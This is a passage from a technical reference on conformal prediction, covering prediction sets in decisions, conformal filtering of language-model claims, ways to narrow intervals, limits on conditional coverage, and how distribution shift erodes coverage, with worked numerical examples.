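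Jessica Hullman, one of the researchers, wrote in a blog post about the experiment that they would ideally have tested sets whose stated coverage was false. But coverage stayed above 80% across all the distorted images, and they would have had to select images very carefully to make it fall as far as the top label's accuracy did. The experiment therefore measures the effect of large sets that still usually contain the correct label, and doesn't show how people perform when coverage has collapsed. The participants in all these studies were also recruited online for low-stakes tasks, and doctors or engineers may use prediction sets differently.

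### Does an average guarantee help someone decide?

The computer scientist Ben Recht doubts that marginal guarantees help much with decisions. Hullman's *When do we expect conformal prediction sets to be helpful?* summarizes his objections. A doctor wants to know about a particular patient, not an average over patients. Acting on the prediction can also change the data and break exchangeability. Recht argues that a single prediction is nearly as good as an interval when people can correct a bad decision later. He also criticizes researchers for caring more about coverage than width, since they can guarantee 95% coverage from two data points, although by the rank rule that interval is infinite.

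Hullman accepts these limitations but disagrees with the conclusion. She thinks a prediction set's value depends on how people use it and what they would have used instead. A set might remind a hurried doctor of a condition they had overlooked, even if its stated coverage is slightly wrong. One reader of the post added that a wrong diagnosis often leaves the doctor with worse options than they had at the start, so correcting it later doesn't fully substitute for knowing the uncertainty.

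*Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (Hullman, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a more specific defence from decision theory. Kiyani and colleagues showed in 2025 that prediction sets are optimal for a cautious decision-maker, meaning someone who chooses the action with the least bad worst case. Suppose a doctor can prescribe a cream or refer the patient to a specialist. A referral has a loss of 2 units whatever the condition. The cream has no loss if the patient has eczema or psoriasis, but a loss of 100 units if it is melanoma. If the prediction set is {eczema, psoriasis}, the worst-case loss for the cream is 0, so the cautious doctor prescribes it. If the set also includes melanoma, the worst case is 100, so the doctor refers the patient. When the set contains the true condition, the loss can't exceed the worst case the doctor planned for. With 90% sets, this holds for at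 least 90% of patients.

A prediction set is too wide if it leaves the decision the same as it would be without a prediction. Without one, the cautious doctor would refer everyone, so a set is useful to that doctor only if it excludes melanoma. Removing psoriasis from a set that contains melanoma makes the set narrower, but the doctor still refers the patient.

The example also shows the limits of the defence. A doctor who minimizes average loss would prescribe the cream if the probability of melanoma were below 2% and refer the patient if it were higher. The doctor can't make this choice from the set alone because, as Hullman and colleagues point out, it doesn't show how credible each label in it is. Accurate probabilities would let users decide for themselves how much weight to give each error, but such probabilities are difficult to obtain when there are many labels.

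Recht's objection to averages is more serious here than the missing probabilities. If 1% of patients have melanoma, sets that never include it can still have 90% coverage, and the cautious doctor would then give every melanoma patient the cream. Hullman notes that some conformal methods guarantee coverage separately for each label, which would rule this out. The defence needs that stronger guarantee for this decision.

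### A worked case: deleting false claims from a language model's answers

Conformal prediction can also filter text, where an empty answer is the equivalent of an infinite interval. Christopher Mohri and Tatsunori Hashimoto introduced this method, conformal factuality, in 2024. It splits a language model's answer into separate claims, scores each for how likely it is to be true, and deletes those with low scores. It guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − α, every remaining claim is true.

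Setting the threshold takes three steps:

1. For each calibration question, find the lowest threshold at which all claims scoring above it are true. This is the highest score of any false claim in the answer.
2. Take the threshold at rank k, by the same rule as for nonconformity scores.
3. For a new answer, keep only the claims that score above this value.

Suppose one calibration answer has true claims scoring 0.95, 0.90 and 0.60, and false claims scoring 0.70 and 0.30. Its threshold is 0.70, which removes both false claims and the true claim at 0.60. If the threshold at rank k is 0.92, a new answer whose highest-scoring claim is at 0.91 loses all its claims. The method still counts the empty answer as correct because it contains no false claim.

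High-scoring false claims therefore make the output less useful, as large errors do in regression. If more than about one answer in ten contains a false claim with a very high score, a 90% guarantee requires a threshold above that score, which also removes most true claims.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-Based LLMs Robust?*, examined how useful filtered answers are for short biographies, competition mathematics problems and questions from a search engine. At strict factuality levels, the filter kept few of the true claims and left many answers empty. These empty answers were failures rather than sensible caution, because in the filtering experiments the model that wrote the answers had a reference text with the information it needed.

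The usual measure, empirical factuality, is the share of answers without a false claim, and empty answers raise it. Chen and colleagues propose four further measures:

- **Non-empty rate:** the share of answers that keep at least one claim.
- **Non-vacuous empirical factuality:** the share of non-empty answers in which every claim is true.
- **Sufficient correctness:** the share of answers with enough correct information to answer the question.
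- **Conditional sufficient correctness:** the same share, counting only questions for which the unfiltered answer was sufficient.

If 40 of 100 answers are empty and 50 of the other 60 contain only true claims, empirical factuality is 90%, but non-vacuous factuality is 83%. The guarantee applies only to the first figure. The second is more relevant to someone reading an answer, because that answer is not empty.

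The fourth measure, conditional sufficient correctness, separates problems caused by filtering from problems already in the original answer. At the 95% level, it was at least as high as sufficient correctness, and the gap was larger for mathematics and search questions than for biographies. Some of the insufficient answers had therefore been insufficient before filtering.

A larger scoring model did not reliably help. The 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model preserved useful answers about as well as the 32-billion-parameter version. On biographies, a small model that checks whether the reference text supports a claim matched or beat the language models at scoring, using less than a hundredth of the computation. In mathematics, the language models kept more true claims.

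All these results depend on a language model, GPT-5 nano, which judged whether the claims were true. On a sample of 200, it agreed with two human raters 76.5% and 77.0% of the time, while the two humans agreed with each other 73.0% of the time. The model agreed with each person about as often as they agreed with each other, but its labels must sometimes be wrong, and the guarantee applies to those labels rather than to the truth.

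Chen and colleagues then broke exchangeability in two ways. In one test, they set the threshold on 50 examples written by GPT-4 and applied it to answers from other models. Factuality fell below the target, particularly at strict levels and most of all in mathematics. Some scoring methods appeared robust when Qwen3-4B wrote the answers, but they deleted many more true claims and were not robust with other models. With only 50 calibration questions, coverage at the 90% level varies by about 4 points between calibration sets even without a shift, so small shortfalls could be chance.

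In the other test, Chen and colleagues replaced 10%, 25% or 50% of the true claims with plausible false ones. GPT-5 nano wrote the false claims, and they kept only those that a model accepted as something it might have written. Factuality dropped sharply as the share of planted claims increased, and in mathematics it fell quickly even at 10%. Each planted claim adds a chance that a false claim will score above the filter's threshold, which was set on answers with fewer false claims. The test is harsher than ordinary use because the selection favored false claims that are hard to detect.

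Also planting false claims in the calibration data raised the threshold. When 25% of the claims were false replacements in both calibration and testing, factuality returned to its target, but many more answers were empty. When false replacements made up only 10% of the calibration claims but 25% of the test claims, factuality remained well below the target. A developer who doesn't know how many false claims to expect has to choose between a threshold that may be too low and one that deletes most of the answer.

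## How can intervals be narrowed without losing coverage?

How to narrow an interval depends on whether its width comes from noise, model error, uneven difficulty or too few calibration points. Better predictions can narrow every interval. Adapting the width to the input usually makes intervals narrower on average, but partly by narrowing them for easy cases while widening them for hard ones.

### Better models, better inputs and more calibration data

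A user can narrow the intervals by switching to a more accurate model and calibrating again, and will keep 90% coverage because the guarantee holds for any model. In *Conformalized Quantile Regression*, Romano, Patterson and Candès (2019) tested several models on eleven datasets, with outcomes such as medical spending, bike rentals and the number of comments on a blog post. They divided each outcome by its average size to make widths comparable. Ordinary split conformal intervals had an average width of 3.06 with ridge regression, 2.24 with random forests and 2.16 with a neural network. Coverage was within 0.1 percentage points of 90% with all three.

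New inputs can reduce errors that no model could avoid with the existing inputs. If live traffic data explained half the remaining variance in the delivery firm's errors, and their distribution kept the same shape, the 90% interval would shrink from 22.4 to 15.8 minutes.

Some models are wrong in a consistent direction, often because they were trained on a different population. If a model underestimates every delivery time by about 10 minutes, an interval centred on its prediction has to extend about 10 minutes in both directions, even though all the errors are on one side. Subtracting the average calibration error from each prediction fixes this. But with few calibration points, that average is unreliable, and subtracting it can make the intervals wider.

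Ashouritaklimi, Cortinovis and Caron (2026), in *Robust Bayes-Assisted Conformal Prediction*, subtract only as much of the average error as the data support. The simpler of their two scores is |r − a·m|, where r is a point's prediction error, m is the average error and

a = max(0, 1 − s²/(n·m²)).

Here s is the standard deviation of the n errors. With 25 errors and s = 5 minutes, an average error of 10 minutes gives a = 0.99, so the score removes nearly all of the bias. An average error of half a minute could easily be due to chance, so a is 0. The formula comes from a Bayesian model that starts by assuming the average error is near zero. If that assumption is wrong, the intervals may be wider than necessary, but they keep their coverage because the method uses full conformal prediction.

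In one experiment, Ashouritaklimi and colleagues took a model trained to estimate age from photographs of people aged 18 to 50, then calibrated and tested it on people over 50. With 25 calibration photographs, the average interval width was 7.9 using absolute errors and 2.7 using the new score. Subtracting the whole average error also gave 2.7, so the gain came from removing the bias rather than from the Bayesian formula. The formula improves on subtracting the whole average when there is little bias and very little data. With five calibration photographs of people aged 18 to 50, intervals were 16% wider than with absolute errors when the whole average was subtracted, and 8% wider with the new score.

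Adding calibration data helps less once the set is well above the minimum size. For people aged 18 to 50, increasing the set from 25 to 50 photographs narrowed the absolute-error intervals from 3.39 to 3.14. Part of that narrowing came from rounding in the rank rule, which gives 92.3% coverage with 25 points and 90.2% with 50. Beyond that size, extra labelled data may be more useful for fitting the model.

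### Dividing errors by an estimated spread

When some inputs are harder to predict than others, scores that adapt to the input can reduce the average interval width. In the earlier example, the errors have a standard deviation of 1 for half the inputs and 3 for the other half. Giving each half its own width instead of a shared one lowers the average width by about 14%. Intervals become 57% narrower for the easy half and 28% wider for the hard half, where the shared width gave less than 90% coverage.

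In practice, the user has to estimate these standard deviations. The oldest approach is the normalised score from the start of this reference, |y − f(x)|/σ(x). The user fits the model f on the training data, computes its absolute errors on the same data, and fits a second model σ to predict those errors. Calibration then works as usual, and because neither model uses the calibration set, the coverage guarantee holds even if σ is badly wrong.

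Romano and colleagues point out that errors on the training data are a poor guide to the size of errors on new data. A neural network that has nearly memorized its training data makes almost no errors on it, so those errors provide little information for estimating σ. Calibration compensates with a large q, which keeps coverage at 90%, but the intervals adapt poorly to difficulty. If the spread is the same everywhere, estimating it only adds noise and widens the intervals. In their experiments, adding a constant to σ to keep it from getting close to zero improved the results considerably.

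### Conformalized quantile regression

Romano and colleagues estimate the two ends of the interval directly, without using training errors. They use quantile regression, an older technique that penalizes overestimates and underestimates differently. For the 95% quantile, the penalty is 0.95 for each minute the outcome is above the estimate and 0.05 for each minute it is below. A small increase in the estimate therefore lowers the penalty by 0.95 per minute for outcomes above the estimate and raises it by 0.05 per minute for outcomes below. These effects balance when 5% of outcomes lie above the estimate.

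By itself, quantile regression doesn't guarantee coverage on new data. Conformalized quantile regression, or CQR, adds the guarantee in four steps:

1. On the training data, fit a lower quantile l(x) and an upper quantile u(x), for instance the 5% and 95% quantiles.
2. For each calibration point, compute the score max(l(x) − y, y − u(x)).
3. Sort the scores and take the one at rank k, as in the basic method. Call it q.
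4. For a new input x, return the interval from l(x) − q to u(x) + q.

The score is positive if the outcome lies outside the estimated range and negative if it lies inside. If the estimated range for an order is 30 to 48 minutes, a delivery that takes 52 minutes has a score of 4, and one that takes 45 minutes has a score of −3. A q of 2.5 widens the range to 27.5 to 50.5 minutes. If the estimated ranges were too wide, q can be negative, and a q of −1 narrows this range to 31 to 47 minutes. An outcome falls in the final interval exactly when its score is at most q, so the ranking argument applies even if the quantile estimates are poor.

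On the eleven datasets, Romano and colleagues found these average widths:

| Score | Random forests | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute error | 2.24 | 2.16 |
| Normalised error | 1.82 | 1.81 |
| CQR | 1.41 | 1.40 |

All six combinations covered about 90%. CQR gave better results than the other two scores on ten of the eleven datasets. Uncalibrated quantile regression with the neural network had an average width of 1.49 and covered only 88.5%, even though it also trained on the calibration points.

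Uneven difficulty probably doesn't explain the whole gain. Medical spending and comment counts can't fall below zero but are occasionally very large. An interval centred on the prediction extends as far below it as above, and much of the lower part is useless. CQR avoids this by estimating each end separately.

The guarantee limits the total share of misses, but not the share on each side. Romano and colleagues also describe a version that calibrates the two ends separately, so that at most 5% of outcomes fall below the interval and at most 5% above. This version increased the average width of the neural network's intervals from 1.40 to 1.58.

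CQR has become a common choice for data whose noise varies across inputs. Sesia and Candès (2019), in *A comparison of some conformal quantile regression methods*, found that it typically gave narrower intervals than another way of calibrating quantile estimates. *Calibrated Conformal Prediction Intervals for Microphysical Process Rates* (2026) uses CQR because ordinary split conformal intervals have the same length for every input.

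### Minimizing width directly

Giving every case 90% coverage does not produce the shortest average interval. Kiyani, Pappas and Hassani (2024), in *Length Optimization in Conformal Prediction*, show this for data with two noise levels. Their rule gives the last row of this table for standard deviations of 1 and 3:

| Intervals | Half-width, easy cases | Half-width, hard cases | Average | Coverage, easy / hard |
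|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 3.85 | 3.85 | 3.85 | nearly 100% / 80% |
| Equal coverage | 1.645 | 4.935 | 3.29 | 90% / 90% |
| Shortest average | 2.04 | 4.22 | 3.13 | 96% / 84% |

For a given overall coverage, the average interval width is smallest when the outcome's probability density is the same at the ends of the easy and hard intervals. If the density were higher at the ends of the easy intervals, widening them slightly and narrowing the hard ones to keep the average width unchanged would increase overall coverage.

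A method that minimizes average width tends to give the hardest cases too little coverage. Xie, Barber and Candès warn about this in *Boosted Conformal Prediction Intervals* (2024) before presenting their method for shortening intervals. Narrower intervals can also lose more coverage if the data later change.

Their method keeps the prediction model and improves the score. It starts from a normalised or CQR score and uses gradient boosting to adjust the interval's ends and the estimated spread in many small steps, each of which aims to reduce the average width after calibration. Boosting uses only the training data, with cross-validation to decide when to stop, so ordinary calibration afterwards gives the usual guarantee. Compared with CQR, boosting shortened the intervals by more than 10% on six of the same eleven datasets, and by 19% on one of the medical spending datasets, but by less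 than 1% on the blog data. The largest reduction compared with normalised scores was 53%.

Xie and colleagues' boosting method can also optimise for even coverage across groups instead of short intervals. With normalised scores on one medical spending dataset, boosting reduced the gap between the worst group's coverage and the target from 15.4 percentage points to 5.7. With CQR, the gap was 5.5 points without boosting, and boosting didn't reduce it.

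*Learning Optimal Conformal Classifiers* (Stutz, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2021) changes how classifiers are trained. Ordinary training rewards a high probability for the correct label, regardless of how large the prediction sets will be. Conformal training simulates conformal prediction on each small batch of training examples. It calibrates on half of the batch, builds prediction sets for the other half, and adjusts the model to shrink sets with more than one label. It replaces the yes-or-no decision to include a label with a smooth approximation, because training relies on calculating how a small change in the model would affect the set.

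Stutz and colleagues discard the thresholds from training and calibrate the finished model on held-out data, which provides the exact coverage guarantee. Prediction sets were consistently smaller on average than after ordinary training. The training can also make sets smaller for some diseases, but sets for others then become larger. *Class Adaptive Conformal Training* (2026) builds on this approach and penalizes sets larger than a chosen target size.

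Changing the score can shrink label sets without retraining the classifier. Stutz and colleagues compared four scores at 99% coverage, using ordinarily trained classifiers on photographs in 100 categories. The average set had 19.2 labels with the worst score and 10.6 with the best, which uses the classifier's probability for each label.

Kiyani and colleagues keep the model and the score but replace the single cutoff q with a function h(x), so the interval contains every outcome whose score is at most h(x). They fit h by alternating between two steps. The first adjusts h to shorten the intervals while rewarding coverage. The second raises that reward if coverage is too low and reduces it if coverage is too high. On the eleven datasets, this shortened absolute-error intervals from 2.16 to 1.68 and CQR intervals from 1.40 to 1.16, with coverage of about 90% for both. Another method that adapts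 the cutoff to the input shortened absolute-error intervals to 1.73, so most of the improvement for those intervals doesn't require this technique.

Because the method fits h on the calibration data, its coverage guarantee is weaker than that of ordinary split conformal prediction, which guarantees an average coverage of at least 90%. Kiyani and colleagues prove only that coverage is close to the target, with an error that shrinks like 1/√n and grows with the complexity of h. A user who wants the stronger guarantee could fit h on one part of the data, then calibrate on another part using the score minus h(x) as the new score.

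### Why no method can guarantee coverage at every input

Adaptive intervals often bring coverage closer to 90% for each kind of input, but they don't guarantee it. Vladimir Vovk in 2012, and Jing Lei and Larry Wasserman in 2014, showed that if an interval is guaranteed to have 90% coverage at every value of a continuous input, whatever the distribution, its expected length is infinite at almost every value. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* explains that this happens because, without assumptions about the distribution, nobody can rule out a sudden change in the outcomes at exactly the input in question.

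A sketch of the proof uses delivery distance as the input. Suppose the firm has 1,000 past deliveries, and a range of distances is so narrow that only one delivery in a million falls within it. The chance that any of the past deliveries falls within that range is at most 0.1%.

A second world could be identical except within this narrow range of distances, where delivery times are spread evenly over 10,000 minutes. The guarantee must hold there too, so for these distances the interval must contain, on average, at least 90% of the 10,000 minutes. But at least 99.9% of the time, the firm would have the same data in both worlds, so the method would return the same interval. In the real world, the expected length for these distances is therefore at least (0.9 − 0.001) × 10,000 = 8,990 minutes.

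The figure of 10,000 was arbitrary. Replacing it with a million raises the minimum to 899,000 minutes, and larger figures raise it without limit. Since distance is continuous, all distances can be divided into ranges this narrow, so the argument applies at almost every distance. It doesn't apply to an input value that occurs repeatedly, such as a postcode, because the firm can collect data for that value. If outcomes change smoothly with the input, some methods approach 90% coverage at each value as the data grow, but they don't guarantee it for a finite sample.

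Requiring coverage only in large groups still leaves intervals wide if the groups can be arbitrary. Suppose a user wants 95% coverage in every possible group that makes up at least 10% of the population. Intervals with 99.5% marginal coverage achieve this, because even if all their misses fell in a group making up 10% of the population, they would miss only 5% of that group. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* proves that no method can do much better. With normal errors of equal spread, 99.5% intervals are 43% wider than 95% intervals, and they require at least 199 calibration points.

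### Guarantees for groups chosen in advance

Useful guarantees are possible if the user names a limited number of groups beforehand. If the groups don't overlap, calibrating each one separately is enough. In the two-noise example, this produces the half-widths of 1.645 and 4.935 without a model of the spread, provided the user knows which cases are hard. Each group needs enough calibration points of its own.

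When groups overlap, as smokers and people over 60 do, one safe approach is to compute a cutoff for each of a person's groups and use the largest, but this can make intervals wider than necessary. Isaac Gibbs, John Cherian and Emmanuel Candès developed a less conservative method in 2023 (journal version 2025). It predicts the 90% quantile of the nonconformity score using a quantile regression with one adjustable number per group. A person's cutoff is the sum of the numbers for their groups. At the best fit, the penalties for scores above and below the cutoff balance within every group, so about 10% of the scores in each group exceed it. As in full conformal prediction, the regression includes the new point with a trial outcome.

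Areces, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Two fundamental limits for uncertainty quantification in predictive inference*, give a bound on this method's coverage error. For d groups and scores without ties, it implies that coverage in a group that makes up a share p of the population differs from the target by at most

d / ((n + 1) × p).

With 20 groups and 10,000 calibration points, coverage in a group that makes up a tenth of the population is within 2 percentage points of the target. With 1,000 points, the bound is 20 percentage points, which guarantees very little, although actual coverage may be much closer to the target.

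The bound applies to the average over calibration sets. For a single calibration set, Areces and colleagues prove that no method of this type can make the worst-case error shrink faster than √(d/n). Halving the error can therefore take four times as much data, and keeping the same accuracy with twice as many groups takes twice as much.

*Kandinsky Conformal Prediction* (Bairaktari, Wu and Wu, 2025) extends the approach to groups that depend on the outcome as well as the inputs. A hospital could then ask for 90% coverage among patients who turn out to have melanoma, which is the guarantee the cautious doctor in the earlier example needed. The paper's main method also fits one regression for all new inputs, whereas the method of Gibbs and colleagues fits a new one for each.

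Intervals can reach the target coverage in each group without becoming wider on average. Kiyani and colleagues simulated data with 20 overlapping groups, where ordinary split conformal intervals covered too few outcomes in the noisy groups and too many in the others. An existing group-wise method brought coverage close to the target in every group, with about the same average width as the ordinary intervals. Their own method also brought coverage close to the target in every group, but its intervals were much shorter and nearly as short as possible.

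### When the inputs don't contain the answer

None of these methods can make up for missing information. If the inputs are almost no help in predicting the outcome, even the narrowest valid intervals are about as wide as those given without a model. The user can then accept less confidence, ask an easier question or decline to predict.

Lowering the confidence level shortens the interval. The delivery firm's interval is 22.4 minutes wide at 90%, 17.0 at 80% and 9.6 at 50%. For a predicted time of 40 minutes, the 50% interval ends at 44.8 minutes, just before the customer has to leave at 45. But half of such intervals miss the actual delivery time, so they are not much use for planning.

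Predicting something easier can narrow the intervals while keeping the confidence level at 90%. A language-model judge whose intervals cover most of a five-point scale might still be able to tell acceptable texts from unacceptable ones. The delivery firm could predict the average time of 25 deliveries instead of the time of each one. If the errors are independent and unbiased, the error of the average has a fifth of the spread of a single delivery's error. The firm would also have to calibrate on averages of 25 deliveries. A 90% interval requires at least nine such averages, which would take 225 past deliveries.

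Abstention works best when the interval's width varies with the input. The firm could quote a time only when the estimated spread is small and otherwise say that it can't predict. However, 90% coverage over all deliveries doesn't imply 90% coverage over those with a quoted time. Some deliveries pass this rule only because the model underestimated their spread, so their intervals will be too narrow. The firm can correct this by fixing the rule in advance, basing it only on the inputs, and calibrating only on past deliveries that would have passed it.

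## How does a change in the data break coverage?

All the methods for narrowing intervals assume that new data will resemble the calibration set. Coverage is the share of new nonconformity scores at or below q, the threshold set in calibration, even if the new data differ from that set.

A change in the data affects coverage only if it alters the share of scores that exceed q. A larger share lowers coverage, while a smaller share raises it and leaves the intervals wider than they need to be.

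### When the inputs change

Polson and Zantedeschi (2026), in *Bayes with No Shame*, simulated covariate shift with an input x between 0 and 1. The outcome y follows a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation 1 + x, so it is noisier where x is larger. The score is |y|, the absolute error of a model that always predicts the true mean, zero. When the calibration inputs are uniformly distributed, 90% of scores are below 2.51, so every interval runs from −2.51 to 2.51.

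Coverage at a given x is the probability that a normal outcome with standard deviation 1 + x falls in this range. It is 98.8% at x = 0, 90.6% at x = 0.5 and 79.1% at x = 1. Averaging over the deployment inputs gives the overall coverage:

| Deployment inputs | Coverage | Half-width needed for 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform from 0 to 1, as in calibration | 90% | 2.51 |
| All near 1 | 79% | 3.29 |
| All near 0 | 99% | 1.64 |
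| Mostly low, with a mean of 0.29 | 94.6% | 2.13 |
| 55% near 0 and 45% near 1 | 90% | 2.52 |
| All near 3, outside the calibration range | 47% | 6.58 |

The row for mostly low inputs comes from Polson and Zantedeschi's simulation, which used 500 calibration points. The shift to mostly low inputs raised coverage, so a user who checked only for missed outcomes would see no problem. But the intervals were 18% wider than intervals calibrated on matching inputs, and they would be 53% too wide if all inputs were near 0.

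When the inputs cluster near x = 0 and x = 1, overall coverage doesn't change, because the higher coverage near 0 offsets the lower coverage near 1. But more than nine in ten misses now occur near x = 1, where coverage is only 79%.

*Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (Wang, Bakman and colleagues, 2025) describes the same effect when the proportions of easy and hard groups change. Overall coverage is an average of the groups' coverages, so it can't fall below that of the worst group. In the example, no change of inputs within the calibration range can push coverage below 79%. Outside that range, this limit doesn't apply, and the calibration data can't show how large the errors are.

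Some shifts in the inputs do not affect coverage. *SteelAgent* (Volkov, Sultimov and colleagues, 2026), a study of models that predict the strength of steel, gives the extreme case of a predictor that is wrong by exactly one unit for every input. Intervals with a half-width of one always contain the true value, even if the inputs move to a different region.

The choice of score can provide similar protection. If the user knows that the standard deviation is 1 + x and divides each error by it, the scores have the same distribution at every x. The half-width becomes 1.645 × (1 + x), and coverage stays at 90% however the distribution of inputs changes. If the user has to estimate the standard deviation, the protection depends on how accurate the estimate is.

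### When the outcomes change

Under label shift, the calculation uses coverage for each outcome instead of coverage at each input. Suppose a classifier's prediction sets include the correct diagnosis for 95% of patients with a cold and 70% of patients with flu. If a fifth of the patients have flu, coverage is 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 70% = 90%. If flu rises to half of all cases in winter, coverage falls to 82.5%.

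Label shift can also occur in the example with noise that grows with x. Suppose outcomes with absolute values above 2.51 rise from 10% to 20% of cases, while the distribution of inputs for each outcome stays the same. Coverage then drops to 80%. The inputs also shift, because large outcomes are more common at high x, but their average rises only from 0.50 to 0.52. That difference would exceed two standard errors only after about 900 deployment inputs.

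Conditional shift can change coverage even when the inputs stay the same. Coverage falls to 74% if the noise grows by half at every x, and rises above 99% if the noise halves. *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2022) makes the same point about noise that drifts over time, where coverage can be too low if the noise grows and too high if it shrinks. A new bias also lowers coverage, which falls to 63% if the average outcome moves from 0 to 2 and the model keeps predicting 0. Dividing errors by 1 + x doesn't help. When the noise grows by half, that score gives 73% coverage, slightly less than the plain error gives.

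Before outcomes for the new data are available, a user can detect covariate shift by comparing the new inputs with the calibration inputs. The labelled calibration data can then show whether the model makes large errors on the inputs that have become more common. Label shift can be detected only indirectly, through a change in the inputs, and only if different outcomes come with different inputs. Conditional shift may not change the inputs at all, in which case a user can't detect it without outcomes.

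In *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift*, Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis (2026) include a real case of conditional shift. They calibrated a low-cost air-quality sensor on data from before December 2004 and tested it on data from the following months. For any single input, at most 1.6% of the later values fell outside the earlier range. But winter conditions and sensor ageing had changed how the sensor's signal related to the amount of carbon monoxide in the air. Weighted conformal prediction can't correct this kind of shift because it adjusts only for changes in the inputs.

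### A bound on the loss

The total-variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any single event. It is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they don't overlap.

If the deployment distribution is within a distance ρ of the calibration distribution, coverage is at least 1 − α − ρ. *Conformal Prediction for Early Stopping in Mixed Integer Optimization* (Clarke and Stellato, 2026) gives a short proof of this kind of result. For a fixed calibration set, whether the interval contains the true value depends only on the new point. Drawing that point from the deployment distribution instead of the calibration distribution therefore changes the probability of coverage by at most ρ, and averaging over calibration sets gives the bound.

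That version assumes all calibration points come from one distribution. Barber and colleagues proved a more general bound, which allows every point to have its own distribution and the points to depend on each other:

coverage ≥ 1 − α − (w₁d₁ + … + wₙdₙ) / (1 + w₁ + … + wₙ).

The term dᵢ is the distance between the distribution of the list of all n + 1 scores and the distribution of the same list after swapping calibration point i with the new point. The user chooses the weights in advance, each between 0 and 1, and gives higher weights to points that probably resemble the new one. In ordinary split conformal prediction every weight is 1, so the loss of coverage is at most the sum of the distances divided by n + 1.

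With equal weights, the proof extends the ranking argument:

1. Call a score "strange" if it is larger than the score at rank k among all n + 1 scores. At most a share α of the scores can be strange, and the interval misses exactly when the new score is one of them.
2. Exchange the new point with calibration point i. The new score is now in position i, so the probability of a miss equals the probability that position i holds a strange score in the exchanged list. This is at most dᵢ higher than the same probability for the original list.
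3. Average over all n + 1 positions. The probabilities for the original list average at most α, because at most that share of the scores is strange. The probability of a miss is therefore at most α plus the average distance.

If the data are exchangeable, every distance is zero and the usual guarantee returns.

In the example with all deployment inputs near x = 1, the two score distributions differ most in the probability of a score below 1.57, which is 71.3% in calibration and 56.8% in deployment. The distance between them is therefore 0.145, and the simple bound guarantees coverage of at least 75.5%, close to the true 79%. Barber and colleagues show that when points are independent and their score distributions are a distance d apart, dᵢ is at most 2d − d². This is 0.27 here, so the general bound guarantees only 63%.

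The bound is much weaker if the distance includes the inputs as well as the scores. Inputs that all lie near 1 barely overlap with inputs spread uniformly from 0 to 1, so the distance is close to 1 and the bound permits zero coverage. Barber and colleagues consider the score-based version an important improvement because it ignores input changes that don't affect the errors.

Even the version based on scores is often too loose to be useful, partly because it ignores the direction of the shift. When all inputs move near 0, the distance is 0.18, larger than for the move towards 1. The simple bound then guarantees only 72% coverage, although actual coverage rises to 99%.

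Gradual drift makes the general bound loose in another way. Suppose the distribution is 0.001 further from the new point's distribution with each step back in time. With 500 equally weighted calibration points, the bound allows coverage to fall by 50 percentage points. If the weights shrink by 1% with each step back, it allows a fall of 20 points. Setting every weight to zero would remove the loss, but the interval would then be infinite.

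The bound also adds the full distance to α, even when α is small. With 99% intervals, a distance of 0.05 allows the share of misses to rise from 1% to 6%.

Users can rarely calculate the distances, because they depend on the deployment scores, which require outcomes. A user with enough outcomes to estimate the distances could count the misses instead. If the weights depend on the data, the distances have to be conditional on the weights, and *Drift-Aware Spectral Conformal Prediction for Non-Exchangeable Streaming Data* (2026) notes that these conditional distances can't be computed from a single stream of data. Barber and colleagues accept that a large bound is meaningless. They suggest using rough knowledge of the shift, such as that it is gradual, to choose weights that probably keep the loss small.

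The bound is more useful for explaining why conformal prediction often works on data that are not exchangeable. In one example from Barber and colleagues, a coin has a 51% chance of landing heads on even days and 49% on odd days. A long enough record would reveal the pattern, so the data as a whole are far from exchangeable. But swapping the outcomes of two days is hard to detect, so the bound limits the loss of coverage to 4 percentage points.

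### Repeated records from the same machine or person

Exchangeability can fail even when nothing changes over time. Suppose an engineer has many records from each of many engines, fits a model on a random selection of the records, and calibrates on the rest. Most engines then have records in both sets, but the model will be used on new engines.

Suppose each engine has its own constant offset, with a standard deviation of 1 across engines, and each record adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 1. With enough records per engine, the model can learn the offsets of the training engines. Its errors on other records from those engines are then only noise, and calibrating on those records for 90% coverage gives a half-width of 1.645. The model has no information about a new engine's offset, so its errors on that engine have a standard deviation of √2, or 1.41. Coverage falls to 76%,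 and restoring it to 90% would require a half-width of 2.33.

Repeated records from one engine can be exchangeable with each other, like the repeated measurements on one firm in Paul and Schaffer's example, but they are not exchangeable with a record from an engine not used in fitting. Lawal and colleagues observed the resulting loss of coverage in simulated jet engine data, and recommend assigning all of an engine's records to either training or calibration.

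Volkov and colleagues simulated 1,636 observations in twelve groups, each with its own offset and its own typical inputs. When they tested on randomly selected observations, 90% intervals covered 90.6% of them. When they withheld two whole groups for testing, coverage averaged 54.3% over 20 runs, with a standard deviation of 28.5 percentage points. The unknown offsets don't account for all of this loss, because the withheld groups also had unfamiliar inputs.

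Keeping all of a person's or machine's records in one set doesn't make the individual records exchangeable. *Class-Conditional Conformal Triage for ICAO Face-Image Compliance under Class Imbalance* (2026) evaluates a system that checks face photographs against an international standard. No person appeared in more than one of the training, calibration and test sets. But the 760 to 1,020 calibration images came from only 55 people, and one person supplied as much as 14% of them. The standard deviation of coverage across people was about 12 percentage points. Having multiple images per person slightly increased the uncertainty about coverage but didn't change its average.

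Calibrating on one randomly chosen record from each person restores the exact guarantee, provided the people are exchangeable and the new record is also chosen at random. With 55 people, that leaves 55 calibration points, too few for a finite 99% interval.

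## How much coverage is lost in practice?

Published tests have found coverage losses ranging from a tenth of a percentage point to the entire target coverage. The loss depends more on how much the model's errors grow, and whether the intervals widen with them, than on how far the inputs shift.

### Engineering models outside their training range

Lawal and colleagues compared 12 methods on seven engineering datasets, with a 95% coverage target. Four methods were conformal. The others take their intervals directly from the model. For example, a deep ensemble is a group of neural networks whose disagreement widens the interval, and NGBoost uses boosted trees to predict both an average and a spread. The researchers tuned every method on the original data only, as an engineer would have to before deployment, and ran each one with five random seeds.

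For each dataset they chose a way in which use might depart from the training data, such as older concrete or hotter days at a power plant. They then tested every method under three conditions:

- In a random split, the training and test data are alike.
- In an overlapping shift, both sets usually span the same range, but high values are much more common in the test data.
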